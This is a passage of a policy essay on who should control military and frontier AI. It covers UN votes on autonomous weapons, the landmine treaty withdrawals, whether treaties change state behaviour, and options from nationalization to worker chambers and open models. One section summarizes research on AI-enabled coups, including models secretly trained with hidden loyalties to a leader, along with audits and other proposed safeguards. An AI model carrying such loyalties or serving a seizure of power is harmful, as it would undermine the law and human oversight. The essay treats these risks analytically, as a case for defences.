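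The United States voted for the 2023 resolution, while insisting that any talks should stay within an existing weapons convention, but voted against the 2025 and 2026 resolutions. Israel moved from abstaining to opposing. India voted against the 2023 resolution but neither opposed nor abstained in the full Assembly vote in 2025. Its position may not have changed much, because in September 2026 Lex International, a group that favours a treaty, still counted India among the key opponents of negotiations, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

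Russia has voted no every year. It argued in 2023 that existing law was sufficient and that autonomous weapons could make fewer errors than human operators. China abstained in 2023, 2025 and 2026. It has said since 2018 that it wants to ban fully autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that a weapon a person could switch off after launch would not count. A French researcher quoted by The Straits Times calls China's position "carefully cultivated ambiguity".

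The change of president seems a better explanation for why the United States stopped supporting the resolutions than their demands, which grew each year. The United States also reversed its vote on a much milder resolution about military AI in general, supporting it in 2024 and opposing it in 2025, when the text proposed only informal discussions and passed by 167 votes to 5. It did not attend those discussions in Geneva in June 2026 (Klare, 2026).

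A state can vote against a text and still accept the principle in it. In 2025 the Assembly demanded, by 118 votes to 9, that humans keep control of the command and communications systems for nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although in 2022 all three had promised to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. President Biden had agreed on much the same principle with Xi Jinping in 2024. The resolution covered more than the final decision to launch, which may explain some of the opposition. Nuclear powers may also object to other states telling them what a rule requires, even when they are willing to follow it.

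Support has also fallen for the non-binding declarations issued at summits on responsible military AI. About 60 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at The Hague in February 2023. The hosts had not invited Russia. In Seoul in September 2024, 61 countries endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and both the United States and China declined.

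### Geneva, November 2026

The best chance of binding rules on autonomous weapons came at a November conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) had reported US and Russian resistance at preparatory talks in September. Before the conference, the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the role observers would play.

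Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the draft changed on the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, so he is not neutral. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an agreement containing prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to that wording, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, the parties agreed to elaborate a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules.

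Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia had obstructed the talks in bad faith, while the United States had sought a consensus, according to Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. The same report says that China and Iran expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one. China risked little by doing so, since Russia was likely to block the protocol anyway.

Most states in the large UN majorities also give up little by voting that way, because few of them could build advanced autonomous weapons soon. Britain, Japan and South Korea are developing AI weapons. None of them voted against or abstained in the full Assembly in 2025, but in Geneva, according to Antena 3, they argued for a non-binding agreement. The votes are much better evidence of which principles states will endorse in public than of what they would give up for them.

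### States that left the landmine treaty

The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines is better evidence, because some of its members came to believe that complying could make them less secure. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they would leave. All five border Russia, which never joined the treaty and has laid mines across much of eastern Ukraine. They argued that they could not give up a useful defence that a possible invader was free to use. Finland had earlier destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty.

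The five states left the treaty lawfully. Their parliaments voted, and their governments gave the required six months' notice and explained their reasons openly. They were more candid than Google was when it deleted its weapons pledge. But the treaty was meant above all for war, and these states abandoned it when war became more likely. They seem to have acted more from fear than greed, which fits Waltz's account of why states put security first.

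Ukraine's case is harder. If a state is at war when its notice period ends, the treaty does not let it leave until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead, although the treaty has no procedure for suspension. A country fighting off an invasion has about as strong an excuse as Pettit's account allows. But the drafters had foreseen a government under exactly this pressure, and their clause did not stop Ukraine from suspending its obligations.

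Like the five, Norway borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it stayed in the treaty. Its leaders may have cared more about the ban, or they may have had less to lose by staying, since Norway's border with Russia is about 200 kilometres long and Finland's is more than 1,300. About 160 states remain members, and most of them are unlikely to be invaded. Later in 2025 the General Assembly backed the treaty by 159 votes to 1. Russia voted against it, and 19 states abstained.

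### Whether treaties change what states do

The landmine withdrawals are a handful of cases, but research on human-rights treaties covers many more countries. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the law professor Oona Hathaway examined genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's place in politics across 166 countries over almost forty years. Countries that had ratified treaties generally had better records than those that had not. But after she accounted for other influences, such as wealth, war and democracy, ratification was often associated with worse conduct than expected, although full democracies sometimes did better.

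Hathaway argued that a government can use a treaty to express support for a principle without intending to act on it. Because monitoring is weak, other countries reward the signature and relax their pressure for real change. This explanation is close to the interest-and-power view of corporate pledges.

Beth Simmons, a political scientist, was more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). She thought treaties worked mainly through people inside a country. Ratification puts an issue on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court and helps campaigners demand that the government keep its word. She combined statistics on civil rights, women's equality, torture and children's rights with case studies, including of how activists and lawyers in Chile and Israel used the convention against torture. Treaties made the most difference in countries that were neither stable democracies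 nor stable autocracies. Stable democracies had less room to improve, and in stable autocracies citizens could not safely organize or expect to win in court.

The two disagree partly because they dealt differently with the fact that governments choose whether to ratify. A government criticized for torture may ratify because of the criticism, and the treaty will then appear alongside torture it did not cause. Hathaway adjusted for countries' known characteristics. Simmons also tried to separate the treaty's effect from the reasons for joining, using factors that affect ratification but should not directly affect torture, such as how difficult a country's constitution makes ratification. This approach is better if those factors affect torture only through ratification, but that is hard to prove.

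They also separated countries by type of government. In an invented example, 30 countries between democracy and autocracy improve by 4 points on a human-rights scale after ratifying, 40 stable autocracies get worse by 3, and 30 stable democracies don't change. The average change is zero, although the treaty helped in 30 countries. In 2014 the political scientist Christopher Fariss found that monitors had become stricter over the decades, so the same conduct earned a worse score in later years, when more countries had ratified. Correcting for this makes the treaties look better than they did in Hathaway's data.

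Simmons's account seems the more persuasive of the two, but it is only partly reassuring about military AI. People can hold their government to a promise only if they learn that the government has broken it. A prisoner knows that his guards have tortured him, and he or his family can tell a lawyer, but someone whose movements an AI system has pieced together from purchased records will probably never find out.

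### Courts and secret programmes

American courts can restrain the government in matters of national security, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic shows, but people who sue need evidence of what the government did to them. Anthropic had that evidence because the president had announced the government's action online. In 2013 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the surveillance of international communications because the lawyers, journalists and rights groups who sued could not show that the government was watching them. A few months later Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, broke secrecy rules by leaking an order proving that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The leak gave the phone company's customers the evidence they needed to challenge that programme. An appeals court ruled it unlawful in 2015, and Congress ended it within weeks.

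Courts also need a law to apply. Outsiders generally cannot sue the Pentagon for ignoring its own ethical principles. Privacy laws can lag behind the technology, as Anthropic argued. In 2018 the Supreme Court held that the police normally need a warrant to get records of a phone's movements from a phone company, but federal agencies have continued to buy similar data from brokers without one. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to stop this, but the Senate never voted on it.

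Emergencies weaken these checks further. Hegseth threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, which dates from 1950 and the Korean War. A president can declare a national emergency alone, but if he vetoes a resolution to end it, Congress needs two-thirds of both houses to override him. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued. The weapons directive also lets the deputy secretary waive the senior review for urgent military need.

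### What Congress has passed

Congress has mostly asked for information about military AI. Its defence act for 2024 required the Pentagon to notify the armed services committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for 2025 requires regular reports, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. It also states as national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires human action. The reporting requirements let some members learn of changes that voters may not hear about, but they don't prevent those changes.

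By the end of April 2026 Congress had not written the directive's rule on human judgement into law, banned autonomous weapons or set specific limits on the military's use of AI for surveillance. Axios reported then that Congress was "far from passing" such safeguards, although campaigners hoped to add some to the next annual defence bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wanted a "five-second rule" that would give a person at least five seconds to consider an attack proposed by an AI system. That is very little time to judge whether a target is a soldier or a civilian, but without a minimum the operator may approve whatever the system proposes.

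A statute would be harder to undo than a directive, which matters because elections change who can issue directives. President Obama restricted the American military's use of landmines in 2014, Trump loosened the restrictions in 2020, and Biden restored them in 2022, all without needing Congress. Each policy was a legitimate result of an election, but an ally or a civilian in a war zone could rely on it only until the next election. The Pentagon's AI principles have the same weakness. A future defence secretary could revive them as easily as Hegseth passed over them, and a later one could drop them again.

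## Who should control frontier AI

Governments set aside inconvenient rules much as companies do, so the interest-and-power view counts against both and cannot by itself settle which should control frontier AI. Someone who distrusts Amodei because he wants Anthropic to win has similar reason to distrust a president who wants to win an election or a war. Amodei shares some of this doubt, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough for the power AI will bring.

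The view does support a way of choosing who should control frontier AI. In 1741 the philosopher David Hume advised anyone designing a constitution to assume that "every man ought to be supposed a knave", though he knew that most people are not. For AI, this means asking what a bad chief executive or president could do under a given arrangement, and who could stop them. People who think some institutions have real commitments can accept the same advice, because good leaders retire, lose elections or sell their shares.

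### How AI could remove a check on power

Even a dictator needs other people to carry out orders. In August 1991, when hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check, because a leader who can replace soldiers, officials and engineers with AI systems would no longer need their cooperation.

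Suppose an unlawful order needs ten soldiers to carry it out, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of obeying. The chance that all ten obey is about 11 percent. If obedient AI systems replace eight of them, it rises to 64 percent. The figures are invented, and real soldiers don't decide independently because they watch what their comrades do, but the example shows how a small chance of refusal by each person can add up to strong protection.

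AI could also strengthen the check. Copies of one model behave much alike, so if a developer successfully trained a model to refuse unlawful orders, it would refuse them wherever it was used. But for the same reason, one hidden instruction could corrupt every copy at once. Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways a small group might exploit such systems and propose safeguards against each.

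| Route to power | Who is well placed to use it | Main safeguards proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Openly making AI systems loyal to one leader | A head of state, who can put them into the army and civil service | Rules that government AI must follow the law and serve no party; several suppliers of military AI; no single person commanding enough military systems to stage a coup |
| Secretly training models to serve someone | Company leaders or senior engineers | Independent audits for hidden loyalties; tight security around training |
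| Keeping the most capable systems for a few people | Company leaders, or a head of state in charge of a national project | Sharing capabilities with several independent bodies; disclosing what models can do and how the developer uses its computing power |

"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that developers put rules against helping with coups in their models' instructions and their government contracts, and that governments make such safeguards mandatory. It also advises against merging AI development into a single project unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

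This forecast concerns systems that could do most of an army's or a ministry's work. For now, people still have to fuel the aircraft and guard the streets. But the safeguards already conflict with American policy. The D.C. Circuit treated training a model to refuse certain tasks as a form of manipulation, so a supplier that trained its model to refuse to help with a coup might risk exclusion. The Pentagon could answer that a coup is not a lawful use, but that is reassuring only if someone other than the people giving the order decides what is lawful.

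### Elected governments

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute bases the case for government control on legitimacy. In Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, he argues that companies exist to sell products and reward investors, while a state exists to serve all its people and, if democratic, answers to them. He also worries that if AI systems learn to improve themselves, one company could turn a small advantage into a lead that nobody can close, and he thinks even a handful of dominant firms would hold too much power. He finds the Pentagon's position defensible for military uses at the technology's current level, but he doubts that governments can remain only customers and occasional regulators as AI enters the rest of life. He quotes Altman, who wrote that it "might be better" if building AGI were a government project.

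Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, makes a harsher argument that does not depend on democracy. His Stratechery article *Anthropic and Alignment* starts from Amodei's own comparison of selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is even roughly as important as nuclear weapons, Thompson reasons, a company that controls it and sets terms for the army's use of it is building a rival power, which no state will tolerate. He concludes that unless Anthropic leaves decisions about use to Congress and the president, it should expect the government to destroy the company or remove Amodei.

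By late November 2026 neither had happened. Anthropic had lost its defence business but kept its two limits, and its other business had grown. Thompson can reply that he was writing about where AI is heading, because he accepted that current models do not rival the army. The more basic objection is that he predicts what a powerful state will do without showing that it ought to do it, since a military dictatorship wouldn't tolerate a rival power either.

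Thompson also endorses the Pentagon's argument about accountability to voters, as put by Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Luckey gives the example of a carrier group off the coast of a hostile country, where someone has to decide whether its presence counts as "defensive". Luckey sells weapons to the Pentagon, but that does not weaken his point about definitions.

A government can control AI without owning it. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department placed two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an export control. The Free Press reported that, according to Anthropic, the control barred foreign nationals from using the models even inside the United States. Alondra Nelson, a scholar of technology policy, says the Trump administration prefers executive discretion to deliberation. In Programmable Mutter's *Who loses from the Anthropic fight?*,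 the political scientist Henry Farrell summarizes her argument that the government gains influence with little oversight from Congress when it buys stakes in companies.

Shareholding also gives the government a reason to protect the companies' profits. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (June 2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders criticize Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a public fund that would hold shares in AI companies. They argue that the companies would expect to get back more in favourable policies than they gave up in shares. They prefer energy taxes and "public AI", which would let governments shape the technology directly as well as regulate private developers.

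Two months later, Schneier and Sanders (2026) went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*. They argue that both firms began with promises to serve humanity and then gave in to the market incentives their founders had feared. They want the government to take over the firms if investors reject them, and they cite America's history of developing space and telecommunications technology for public benefit. Nationalization would remove the shareholder pressure that did much to defeat OpenAI's original safeguards.

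If the government nationalized frontier AI, the president would direct both the army and the country's best AI systems, and the researchers, executives and investors who might now object would be government staff or gone. This is the most serious objection to nationalization, and it applies however good the current president is. Nationalization would also be difficult in practice, because a government can seize offices, chips and model weights but can't easily make researchers do good work for it. *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, by jhallard, connects this difficulty with coercion and tacit knowledge, meaning skill that nobody has written down. OpenAI's board had formal control of the company in 2023, but this gave it little power once nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

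### Private firms under law

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration until 2025, defends private control as a limit on the state. In *Clawed*, a March 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, he argues that a company's right to refuse a sale protects more than its owners. He imagines the military asking Google for everyone's individual search records and threatening to designate the company a supply chain risk if it refuses. If the government can do that, he thinks, private property and the freedom to hold and act on different ideas mean little.

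Ball also points out that defence contracts routinely restrict the military, in answer to the complaint that suppliers have no business doing so. A manufacturer may certify a jet only for certain conditions, and a satellite company may bar the use of its service in some countries. Ball concedes that Anthropic's limits were closer to policy than to engineering. He contrasts a warranty that lapses above a certain altitude with an order never to fly above it, and he thinks the military should probably refuse terms that resemble the order. In his view, the proper way to set policy is to pass a law. He adds that Americans who want something done soon have largely given up on Congress, so they use contracts for purposes they are poorly suited to.

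Ball argued that the Pentagon should have cancelled its contract with Anthropic and written a purchasing rule to keep such terms out of classified work. Anthropic would have lost that business, and the government would not have needed to threaten the rest of the company. Ball also warns against equating democratic control with government control. He joined OpenAI in June, after writing the essay, so he now has a stake in private control.

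One reason a company can be a poor check is that it may have too much power over the state. Farrell argues that governments have contracted out so much of their work that they can no longer do some basic tasks without private suppliers. His example is Elon Musk's Starlink, which provided internet access in Ukraine during the war. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, had to plead with Musk to allow a few weeks for arranging a contract that would stop him from switching the service off.

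A company may also have too little power to restrain the state. A state needs only one willing supplier, and the Pentagon found several after Anthropic refused its terms. A company can check the government only when it has something the government cannot soon replace, and that is when its power looks most like Musk's over Ukraine. This seems the strongest objection to relying on firms to restrain the state. Even so, a public refusal can alert Congress and the courts to a use of AI that they would not otherwise have heard about.

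Farrell also argues that companies close to the government have a selfish reason to want limits on its power. If Trump could use the Defense Production Act to dictate terms to Anthropic, a later Democratic president could use it on Musk's companies or on Palantir. Farrell cites Nikhil Kalyanpur's argument that wealthy allies of authoritarian rulers often end up at their mercy. So a rule against arbitrary punishment might win support even from people who care only about their own interests, provided they expect their political allies to lose an election eventually.

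### An international project

Some writers argue that no single country should control frontier AI. Their usual model is CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its member states contribute roughly according to their national income but have one vote each. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar think the satellite organization Intelsat is a more realistic example. The United States and ten other countries founded it in 1964 to build a global communications network, and its first satellite was in orbit within a year. Each member's share of the vote depended on its investment, so the United States began with about 61 percent, but for important decisions it also needed the support of partners holding at least 12.5 percent.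 A later agreement capped any one member's share of the vote at 40 percent.

The United States might share control of an AI project of this kind out of self-interest, especially if it feared that its lead was temporary. In 1964 it had the best rockets and satellites, much as it has many of the leading AI companies now, and it gave up some control in return for money, customers and its allies' cooperation. In an AI project, its partners would gain a say that they don't have when they only buy American models.

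Rival states might not join an international AI project. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and set up a competing organization, Intersputnik, in 1971. Having two satellite networks posed little danger, but two AI projects might race each other. Some proposals would therefore forbid anyone else to build the most advanced systems, a restriction CERN never had to impose on colliders. One example is the Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis described in 2023.

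Enforcing such a ban against a nuclear power is the hardest part. States often comply with treaties because they want others to comply, so Thompson's claim in Stratechery that international law is "fake" because no body has the power to enforce it is too strong. But a member that thought it was about to fall behind would have much to gain by leaving, as five countries bordering Russia did when they left the landmine treaty. If the ban held, the project would have no competitors, and whoever ran it would be a more tempting target for a takeover than any single company.

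### Open models

Thompson would prefer that the American government, rather than Amodei, control closed models, but he would like some models to be open. Developers of open models publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and alter them. He argues that closed systems give their owners unimaginable power. He thinks the plan to leave AI to a few careful companies has already failed because others have such strong incentives to build it. He also expects AI to be the best defence against AI, which would make wide access safer than narrow access.

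Open models appeal to people who worry about a single controller. No company can cut off a customer who already has the weights, and no government can suppress the technology by threatening one supplier. An engineer in a small country can examine the model for hidden loyalties, though finding them among billions of weights is very hard.

The chief objection to publishing a model is that nobody can recall it, even if the developer later learns that it can help make a biological weapon. Users can also retrain it to remove its refusals. Thompson's point about defence applies fairly well to computer security, since defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws first. It applies less well to biology, because an attacker may need only one success, while defenders have to develop, test and distribute a vaccine.

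Open models also do little against a powerful state. A person with a copy on her laptop can't stop an agency from buying her location records, and the agency can run far more copies than she can. The agency also wouldn't need a supplier's permission, so the limits that Anthropic fought over would disappear. Distributing weights widely doesn't make chips and data centres less concentrated, and it depends on companies continuing to publish the weights. In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg explained that Meta could do so partly because selling access to models was not its business. A company in that position may stop publishing if it finds that selling access is profitable.

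### Workers and citizens inside the firm

Each of these positions leaves the company's own hierarchy alone or replaces it with another, while the sociologist Isabelle Ferreras would change it. In *Ethical and Safe AI Development*, Ferreras (2025) argues that regulators who act early may stop useful work they don't understand, but if they wait, the companies will have shaped the rules. The people who build the systems know about problems sooner than anyone outside the company.

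She proposes that every AI company have two chambers, one elected by shareholders and the other by workers. Both would have to approve the main strategic decisions, and they would jointly choose the top managers. She compares a company that answers only to its investors with a Britain governed by the House of Lords alone. Her plan would give workers more power than they have in large German companies, where they elect half the supervisory board but a chair from the shareholders' side breaks ties.

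Ferreras's plan would let workers vote on decisions that they now petition about. Google's managers could sign the Gemini agreement within about a day of receiving their staff's letter, but under the plan they might first have had to win a majority in the workers' chamber. Nobody knows how that vote would have gone, since only a small minority of the workforce signed the letter.

OpenAI's experience suggests otherwise, because its staff sided with the chief executive against the board when many of them were about to sell shares. Employees with large shareholdings are investors too, and a workers' chamber made up of them might often agree with the investors' chamber it is supposed to balance. Ferreras's plan would work better if it gave votes to contractors and others without shares. Even then, AI workers are a small and mostly well-paid group, and they have no mandate from the people whom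 models are used to monitor or replace at work.

Companies have given citizens a much smaller role. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, asked about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results. The experiment showed that a company can turn public preferences into training instructions. But Anthropic chose the subject and was free to ignore the results. A citizens' panel would constrain a company only if the company needed the panel's consent to release a model or sign a contract.

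### Whom the public trusts

Three surveys taken around the time of the Pentagon dispute asked Americans about control of AI. Anthropic (2026) published the largest, which drew its respondents from the polling company YouGov's online panel. The pollster Morning Consult ran a smaller one for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, which published the results in *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026). Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) covers registered voters.

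| Survey | Sample | What people had to judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November–December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Whether they trust each institution to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | Independent experts 43%; federal government 20%; international bodies 20%; state and local government 19%; AI companies 15% |
| ITIF, 25 February 2026 | 1,976 adults | Whom they trust most on AI decisions | Independent scientific or ethics board 22%; the military 14%; AI companies 14%; not sure 25% |
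| ITIF, same survey | The same | Whether AI companies may restrict uses, "including banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons", or must give the military full access | May restrict 53%; must give access 29% |
| Change Research, 8–12 March 2026 | 1,541 registered voters | What should happen if a company does not want the military to use its software "for certain purposes" | Company decides 42%; they work out a compromise 23%; military may use it 17% |

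The two surveys measured trust differently, so their results for independent experts do not show a fall in trust. Anthropic's figures add up to more than 100 percent, so people could evidently name several institutions, while the other survey reported the single most trusted one. Both found more trust in independent experts than in companies or the government. That is awkward for all five positions, because none of them puts independent experts in charge. Even if one did, somebody would still have to choose and pay the experts.

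Public support for letting companies set limits depends on how the question is worded. In the Morning Consult survey, 67 percent agreed that technology companies have a responsibility to set limits even if the government disagrees. Support fell to 53 percent when the alternative was full military access for national security, even though the question mentioned two uses that most respondents disliked. When Change Research included a compromise option, 42 percent sided with the company. Some people who seem to favour private control may simply oppose mass surveillance.

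Party loyalty matters more once a question names the two sides. In the Morning Consult survey, 65 percent of Republicans agreed that companies have a responsibility to set limits. Two weeks later, when Change Research described the dispute between Anthropic and Hegseth, only 14 percent of Republicans sided with the company, compared with 78 percent of Democrats. The samples and questions differed, so the results don't show that people changed their minds, but they suggest that many people judge a controller partly by whether they like it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) is consistent with this, finding that Democrats had become more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. Voters who trust the government only while their own party runs it have some reason to want limits that will outlast the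 next election.

In late February, 56 percent of respondents told Morning Consult that they had heard little or nothing about the dispute. The public may have a more settled view that someone should supervise the companies. In Anthropic's survey, 71 percent wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI, though only 20 percent trusted the federal government to make decisions about it. These views are compatible as long as someone else can overrule the government.

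### Who can hold a controller to its word

The alternative to the interest-and-power view is that institutions can be held to what they say. If that is right, an arrangement should make promises clear and enable outsiders to discover and penalize breaches. Private firms under law do best on this test because they cannot change the statutes that bind them, and regulators, auditors, customers, employees and journalists can all put pressure on them. Two attorneys general kept OpenAI's nonprofit in control of its business, and reporters led Microsoft to enforce its own rule.

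Nationalization would remove much of the separation between AI developers and their regulators. From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote commercial nuclear power and regulate its safety, and critics complained that it usually put promotion first. Congress divided the two jobs between separate agencies in 1974. A government that owned the leading AI developer would have a similar conflict of interest, and it could classify the evidence of a broken promise. Courts and Congress could still act, but only if they learned that the promise had been broken.

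With open models, there is hardly anyone to hold accountable. A developer can attach a licence that forbids certain uses, but it cannot take the model back or see most of what users do with it. The members of an international body could use inspectors and votes to hold it to its charter. But the members with the most voting power would also have the most to gain from bending the rules, so the smaller members' power to block decisions would matter more than the charter's wording.

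Workers are often the first to know that a company has broken a promise, so they are useful under any of these arrangements. Ferreras cites an open letter in which AI employees complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from warning the public. A legal right to speak to a regulator would help even without a second chamber. However, some of the people best placed to report a breach work on classified contracts and could go to prison for telling a journalist.

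Making the state keep its word is therefore the harder part of the problem, and private control only partly solves it. A firm can expose what the government wanted by refusing a contract, but once it signs, it usually can't see how the government uses its AI. Someone inside the classified system has to check that use. The obvious candidates are inspectors general, who investigate government departments from within and can report to Congress. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's. A law that let inspectors examine every military use of AI would be much less effective if the president could remove anyone who found a breach.
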